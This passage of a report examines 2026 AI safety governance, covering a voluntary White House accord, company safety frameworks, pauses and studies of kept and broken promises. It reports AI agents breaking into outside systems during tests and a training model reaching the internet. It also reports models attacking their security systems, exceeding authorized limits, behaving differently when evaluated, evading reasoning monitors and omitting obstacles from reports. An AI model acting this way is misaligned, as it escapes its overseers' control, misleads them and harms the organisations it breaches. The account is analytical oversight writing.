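The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. They added that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into laws or regulations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) takes this to mean that the signatories don't support immediate legislation.

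#### What the signatories left open

The Accord doesn't specify who chooses the auditor. Each company promises to work "with" one, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government hasn't appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method, so each company will probably choose and pay its own. The signatories didn't define "independent" or specify what qualifications an auditor needs, how often audits take place or what records the auditor can see.

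The auditor reports to the board committee. The company doesn't have to publish the results, according to PYMNTS. The four layers also include no promise to send them to the government. If an auditor found that the controls had failed, the committee would be responsible for fixing them, but people outside the company might not find out.

The Accord has no penalty for a breach and no procedure for expelling a company or hearing a complaint. President Trump called it "morally binding" and described it as self-policing.

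The auditor also checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company that set itself a low standard could do well. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit has the same weakness, but the Act would require the company to publish the framework that the auditor checks, so readers could see whether the standard was low. Under the Accord, the company can keep both the standard and the result private.

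The plan to set common standards could also violate antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing on how to build their products. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. The signatories can't exempt their safety agreements from antitrust law, though Congress could.

### The 2023 and 2026 promises compared

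The next table compares the companies' promises in the White House's 2023 list with those in the Accord. It does not show how well they kept the older promises.

| Subject | July and September 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external security testing before release | Monitoring during training and deployment; no separate promise to test before release |
| Outside experts | Carry out part of the testing | Assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work |
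| Sharing information | With other companies, governments, civil society and academics | Regular meetings of the companies to set standards |
| Protecting model weights | Invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Not among the four layers |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Help third parties discover and report them | Not among the four layers |
| AI-generated content | Develop watermarks or similar ways to identify it | Not among the four layers |
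| Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | Not among the four layers |
| Bias, discrimination and privacy | Prioritize research on them | Not among the four layers |
| AI for society's problems | Develop systems that help solve them | Not among the four layers |
| Models breaking into systems | No specific promise | Ensure that models don't do it |
| Internal checking team | None | A team that checks the controls and has problems fixed |
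| Board oversight | None | An independent committee that receives reports |
| Legislation | The administration would pursue it | It may make sense over time |

The Accord is stronger on how a company governs itself. A promise to have a board committee is easier to check than a promise to prioritize research, since the committee either exists or doesn't. The Accord also covers training, which matters because several of the year's worst incidents involved unreleased models.

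But the 2023 promises did more than the Accord for people outside the companies. Customers, researchers and officials could use a public report on a model's limits or a channel for reporting flaws. The Accord's reports stay private unless the company releases them. Leaving out model weights is hard to justify, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the four layers.

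Some of the promises missing from the shorter list may be covered elsewhere. Companies already publish information about their models, some of it required by state law. The signatories also described the four layers as additions to whatever else they do, so they are not released from older promises.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the December dates

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October after meeting the companies' leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), leads it. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office.

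El Cronista noted that the task force at first had no stated connection to enforcing the Accord. It got one on 15 October, when it held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, now run a working group on the Accord, and Michael is building a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that participants didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

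According to Hindustan Times, the charter also has the task force study whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The final report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. Sacks, who fought the May order, is an outside participant.

Stan counts the 120 days from the charter's adoption, which puts the deadline on 12 February 2027. A recommendation to make reporting mandatory would therefore reach a Congress controlled by Democrats.

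#### Reporting without a law

The task force began telling companies to report incidents before it had answered its own question about the law. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website in August and one more in May. The department didn't process any of them, and the model didn't compromise the department's systems, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Anthropic also confirmed several incidents in its own report but didn't name the systems involved.

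The task force's leaders responded that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and described reporting as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. But they named no deadline, penalty or legal authority. The charter calls for studying whether to create a general legal duty to report, which suggests that companies don't already have one.

MeriTalk (2026) reported that Clayton told Anthropic to help the affected organizations, fix their systems and prevent a repeat. Anthropic told the task force that the activity had stopped. A company that needs the government's goodwill may well obey such an instruction, so informal pressure can work in a single embarrassing case. It works less well when officials don't know about an incident, and a reporting duty matters most in those cases.

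#### Self-regulation on the Wall Street model

Clayton has pointed to finance as an example and may let the AI industry set up a self-regulatory organization, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them.

The comparison with securities brokers strengthens the case for legislation. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which the SEC supervises, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. An AI developer expelled from a purely voluntary body could keep training models.

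MeriTalk reports that Kupor has suggested auditors could report to company boards while the government could still check compliance and take enforcement action. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, could pursue a company that lied to customers about its safety controls, but a company that publishes nothing about its audits makes few claims the agency could test.

#### What is due by January

The Accord had no timetable until the task force met the signatories on 3 December. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, 93 days after the signing. They are also to form their internal teams and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. CNA reports that they committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees' review by the same date is only an aim.

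The auditors should be in place a month before the minimum standards are, so at first they may have no settled standards to audit against, though a good auditor could use that month to help the company find gaps. Neither deadline had passed in early December, so it is too early to judge whether the companies are keeping the Accord.

Democrats have criticized the task force. Trahan told CNN that the task force had no durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Gottheimer questioned whether the group would produce real protections or just good publicity.

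### Why the voluntary route keeps winning

A voluntary agreement needs approval from far fewer people than a statute does. A bill can't become law unless the Senate passes it, but the Accord needed only Trump and six executives. A company that objects can stay out without stopping the others, as Amazon and Microsoft did.

Voluntary arrangements are also quick to make. The Accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay calling for slower AI development, and Trump signed the revised June order 12 days after canceling the first ceremony. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, has waited more than four months for a hearing. Speed is an advantage in a field where a new model can change the main worry within weeks.

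Companies find it easier to join an agreement when they can easily leave it. A company that dislikes a statute may have to wait years for Congress to repeal it, but if an audit under the Accord proves pointless or expensive, the company can drop it and accept some bad press. Officials have the same freedom, since the June order lasts only as long as a president wants.

The Accord's vagueness about legislation also helped. OpenAI and Anthropic had called for mandatory federal rules earlier that month, while Trump opposed new rules. All three could accept the remark about codifying the steps "over time". Supporters of a law could treat the Accord as a first draft, while opponents could use it as a reason not to write one.

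Because any company can refuse to sign, a voluntary agreement can't go much further than the least willing signatory will accept. Crowell & Moring point out that many developers already had internal safety teams before they promised to have them. Outside audits and board committees go further, but without public results or penalties they are much easier to accept.

Such agreements may also make Congress less likely to act, since an official asked what the government is doing about AI can point to a signed document. The timing doesn't settle whether they have this effect. Congress failed to legislate after the 2023 commitments, but it has also failed to legislate on many technologies without any such commitments. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill six weeks after the Accord, so the Accord hasn't satisfied everyone.

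The administration still had binding options despite the deadlock in Congress. EY writes that requiring approval before release would probably need legislation, except in the government's own purchasing. Officials could refuse to buy models from companies that hadn't passed a test, and most frontier developers want federal customers. Trump could also try to restore the 2023 reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, if Congress keeps that law in force. Biden imposed the duty without a vote in Congress, but a later president could cancel it again on the first day in office.

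## How do the companies' own safety policies work, and did they hold in 2026?

Many of the controls that the Accord's auditors will check come from the companies' own safety frameworks, which are older than the Accord. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024.

Until 2026, it was hard to tell whether the companies' safety policies would make them do anything expensive. That year, an OpenAI model reached the company's strictest threshold for the first time, and agents from two companies broke into outside systems during tests.

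### From a dangerous capability to a release

The frameworks follow roughly the same steps. A company first names an ability that could lead to mass harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold for how capable a model must be before ordinary precautions stop being enough. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds: "High", where a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", where it could open up new ones. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

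Next the company tests the model. Testers have to try hard to bring out the ability in question, because a determined attacker might bring out an ability that a half-hearted test missed. Only seven of the 12 company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* address this problem.

If the model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, or restricting who gets access. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it, because a model that is very good at hacking could do damage from inside the laboratory.

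The company then decides whether the safeguards are good enough for a release and publishes some account of its findings. OpenAI publishes a "system card" with its major models, and Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The release decision is the hardest step for outsiders to check. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and two careful people could disagree about that after reading the same test results.

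### Who decides, and who can change the rules

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Google requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case before the company deploys a model broadly, according to Conduct Atlas's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest version's stricter security standard but calls its governance section thin.

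Anthropic also makes its own release decisions. But since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic has also given the trust the power to approve the reviewers. On paper this is the best check of the three, though it doesn't let the trust veto a release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
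|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Who decides on a release | The company's leadership | The company's leadership, after advice from an internal safety group | An internal governance body, which must approve a safety case |
| Who else can look into it | A trust can request an outside review and approve the reviewers | A committee of the board | Few outsiders, on Frontier Risk's reading |
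| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; OpenAI promised changes in August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |

A company can rewrite its safety policy without outside approval. All 12 policies that METR compared included a provision for updates, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set no such conditions.

The companies revise their policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Revisions can improve a policy. One of them gave the trust its new powers, and a policy unchanged since 2023 would be badly out of date. But a company can use the same procedure to loosen its policy just when the policy starts to cost it money. State and European laws have begun to limit this freedom, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices match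 those laws.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI applied the whole procedure to its Astra model. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

In early August 2026, OpenAI got worrying results from a few days of internal tests on Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI was right to act before it was sure, because waiting for proof would have meant running a possibly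 Critical model under weaker controls.

The new controls increased computing use and delayed projects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated on 18 August that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the work it covered. If the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Many Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August because nobody had yet moved them to the more secure systems.

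On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored perfectly on an existing hacking benchmark, but the company suspected it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then watched Astra find unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turn them into working attacks.

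The evidence for the safeguards was less impressive. In a test of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, though OpenAI has other defenses besides the model's own refusals.

A second test checked whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. But Astra may behave better in tests than elsewhere, because it can tell when people are testing it. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as already "highly evaluation aware".

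OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and, later, defenders in a special program. It accepted that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate work for everyone else, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. The wider release began on 3 September.

OpenAI says it followed its policy, and the policy changed what it did. But the company also wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the safeguards and stood to profit from the release. It declared the safeguards sufficient 25 days after its first public warning.

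### The pauses

Astra's release was one of several times in 2026 that a company slowed down for safety reasons.

| When | Company | What it held back | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Several weeks | The breach and the first results on Astra |
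| By the end of August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Breaches of three organizations during tests |
| From 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet |
| October | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved it | Poor results in internal safety tests |
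| November–January | Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

Most of these pauses followed an incident, which weakens them as evidence that the frameworks work. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems would probably stop and look for the cause even without a written policy.

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned October release in response to test results. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do. OpenAI later cited this as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

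The delay to the product line was short, however. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity. It was also OpenAI's first released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. According to the system card that thezvi discusses, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, but its ability to evade monitoring is a problem because the company relies on monitoring to catch what training misses.

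The September pause shows the monitoring had at least become faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

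OpenAI is trying to make this kind of caution routine. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company admits that a full safety case, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, is still an aspiration.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

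For more than two years, Anthropic's policy contained a stronger promise than any OpenAI makes now. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

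The new version separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it plans to do itself. Its own plans appear in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". According to GovAI, Anthropic says the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, though missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company. In April Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. A company can meet goals like these without giving up any releases, although Anthropic did replace the first goal with more detailed ones.

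Anthropic's reason for the change was that if the most careful laboratory stops while the others continue, the less careful ones will build the most capable models, and the world may be no safer. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. The objection is serious because the pledge was valuable only if Anthropic would keep it when doing so was difficult, and the company withdrew it before anyone could find out whether it would.

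OpenAI had made a similar change earlier. It once said it wouldn't release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI said it might release a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar.

### Breaches and late notices

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face drew more attention than any other failure. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

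OpenAI doesn't seem to have broken its framework on dangerous models. The framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. Astra was the first model at that level, and OpenAI says it wasn't involved in the accident. The agents therefore ran on lower-rated models that OpenAI was testing internally, so neither the requirements before release nor those during development clearly applied.

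OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap, because it didn't cover every test in which a model could use tools. The company has since replayed the agents' recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today reports that the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. OpenAI designed the system after studying this incident, which made the test somewhat easier, but the result still suggests that better monitoring could have prevented the breach.

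On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his claim that OpenAI's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the 80 incidents could include minor ones as well as serious breaches.

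The longest known delay may be in Australia, where in June an AI agent got into a portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice only in September, at least nine weeks later. Anthropic was also slow, disclosing on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April.

A long delay in disclosing an incident doesn't prove that the company hid it, because a company may take weeks to discover what its agents did. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline wouldn't address slow detection, since it would start only when the developer reasonably believed an incident had occurred. The affected organization can't check for damage or fix the vulnerability until someone tells it, so an internal policy that lets the developer decide when to do so protects it poorly.

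### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI that day, promising evaluators "employee-like access."

Under Anthropic's program, METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Outsiders could hardly have measured this without access to the company's records.

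OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. The fourth, Apollo Research, will have six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims:

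- Training hasn't rewarded models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behavior.
- Models haven't tried it during internal use.
- Monitoring would reveal the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out the terms, which offer decent protections for an outside researcher. OpenAI can black out confidential information, but it can't black out a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

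The evaluators still have much less access than employees do. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. Casual conversations can point an evaluator to a problem that nobody thought to put in the files.

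Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. He isn't neutral, but he knows the subject because he was the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that no standards exist yet for such programs and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The first phase is an improvement on inviting testers in shortly before a launch, but it isn't what Altman promised in September.

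### One company can't bind another

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said on 30 November that it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to help with research on its successors.

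Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic had paused anyway. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, so investors didn't seem to mind, though share prices move for many reasons.

Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic could delay its own model for six weeks or six months without affecting that schedule. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster this year, and a slower pace would halve a laboratory's risk:

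| Laboratories that slow down | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| One | 8.7% |
| All five | 4.9% |

A laboratory that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of its delay but removes only about a tenth of the danger. The benefit is even smaller if its customers move to faster, less careful rivals.

This is also the best argument for letting a company relax its rules when a rival releases first. But if every company has such a clause, the problem gets worse, because the least cautious company can release first and so let all the others relax their rules.

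OpenAI made the same complaint on 30 November, saying that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Altman and Brockman proposed common standards that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model passes a set level, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

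The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It also relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and a rival would have trouble trusting a limit it couldn't check.

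Companies could try to bind one another by contract, but they would risk breaking competition law. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day he published it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

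The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a deal existed, since executives can agree with an essay without agreeing to do anything. Google's releases that autumn also suggest it had not promised to slow down. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from discussing a shared testing standard or a joint delay. Amodei had foreseen this problem, and his essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

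The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to hold back, which is the only way the companies could bind each other without the government's help. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

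## When are voluntary commitments kept, and what can they not do?

AI companies have made safety promises to governments since 2023, and researchers have tried several times to check whether the companies kept them. Most of the promises didn't require a company to publish proof, so outsiders often can't tell a broken promise from one that a company kept quietly. Chemical makers and nuclear operators have regulated themselves for much longer, and research on them gives a better idea of when a promise works without a legal penalty.

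### The promises to the Biden White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight promises of 2023. Fifteen signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises were too general to score directly, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no tests that quote the original wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three tests, on storing them securely, detecting insider threats and limiting access to staff who need it.

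A company passed a test if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and test. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

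| Promise | Average score | What explains the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated content | 92% | Half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly passed by default |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | The tests are very broad, such as whether a company works to "advance privacy" |
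| Share information | 53% | All 16 had joined a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the government non-public information |
| Test models for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered every kind of risk in the promise |
| Help with society's problems | 35% | No company passed the test on helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
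| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | The paper gives both figures |

The two figures for model weights differ because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. Its detailed table has Palantir passing all three tests, which gives 23 percent, but its text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, which gives 17 percent. On either figure, the promise about model weights has the least public evidence behind it.

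A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may have protected its weights well and kept the details from potential thieves. Public reporting is different because the companies promised to publish, so not publishing is itself a failure. They failed 40 of the 112 tests in that category, though some of those failures may not be breaches, since the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available.

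The scoring could also be too generous. Meta passed the test on protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the promises. Every company described its models' abilities, for example, but a company selling a model would do that anyway.

### The Seoul commitments

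At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a more demanding set of commitments to governments, and the total later reached 20. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework. If it couldn't keep a model's risk below the thresholds, it would not develop or release the model.

By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One of the three, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none in June 2026. These missing frameworks are much better evidence of broken promises than most of the zeros in the White House study, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

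The other 12 companies did publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyzes, treats and governs risk. It gave low scores and found many commitments so vague that a reader couldn't predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

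They took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades, and they accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also scored documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a badly written framework would do poorly. But vagueness is still a problem for the Seoul promises, because a company could keep its promise to publish a framework without committing to much.

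### The 2026 safety index

The most recent broad assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July. The institute is an advocacy group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a company survey up to 3 June 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where a B is 3.0. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

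According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the grades, six of the nine companies also failed on "existential safety", which covers their plans for controlling extremely capable AI.

These grades measure how good a company's practices are, and not whether it keeps its promises. A company that promised very little and did all of it could still fail. Each expert also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. At least one of them campaigns for stricter laws. (Sneha Revanur leads Encode, the safety group that has fought OpenAI over state bills.)

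The index found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The experts' evidence predates the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's summer pauses, so the grades reflect neither.

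### Broken, withdrawn or undisclosed

People often describe all these failures as broken promises, but the evidence supports that only for some of them.

| What outsiders can see | Example | Fair conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A company promised to publish something and hasn't | The eight Seoul signatories without a framework | Broken, or at least late |
| A company promised to do something and has published no evidence of it | Most of the zeros for protecting model weights | Unknown |
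| A company changed its promise | The pause pledges | Withdrawn |
| Almost any conduct would fit the wording | "Protecting children" | Impossible to judge |

Outsiders can do little about the unknown cases without a reviewer inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how such a reviewer could work. The simplest method is to grade each commitment as written, but two reviewers could easily give different grades. The reviewer could instead turn each commitment into specific controls. For example, "We protect our model weights" might become a rule that a reviewer can test in an afternoon: only 40 named employees can reach the weights, and a security team checks the access log every week.

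The auditors the companies are hiring under the Accord could do this work and resolve many of the unknown cases, at least for the companies' boards.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry began a similar experiment in 1989. Public trust had collapsed after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, found that they emerge in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves. The Accord, which followed a summer of AI break-ins, fits this pattern.

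Responsible Care told companies which practices to follow but set no targets for results. A company had to reduce its waste continually but chose the amount itself, so in principle it could comply by using less office paper. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

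King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions figures that 3,606 chemical facilities reported to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and checked whether the facility was cleaner or dirtier than expected.

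They found that dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the program and that members improved no faster than non-members. Members improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies and between facilities, so they warned against concluding that the program did harm. Members may also have reported their initial emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier relative to non-members than they were.

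Total toxic emissions in the industry fell by almost half over the period, so members could have truthfully claimed large improvements. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the program probably hadn't caused them. Counting the AI companies that have published frameworks or formed board committees makes it similarly easy to credit voluntary commitments with improvements they may not have caused.

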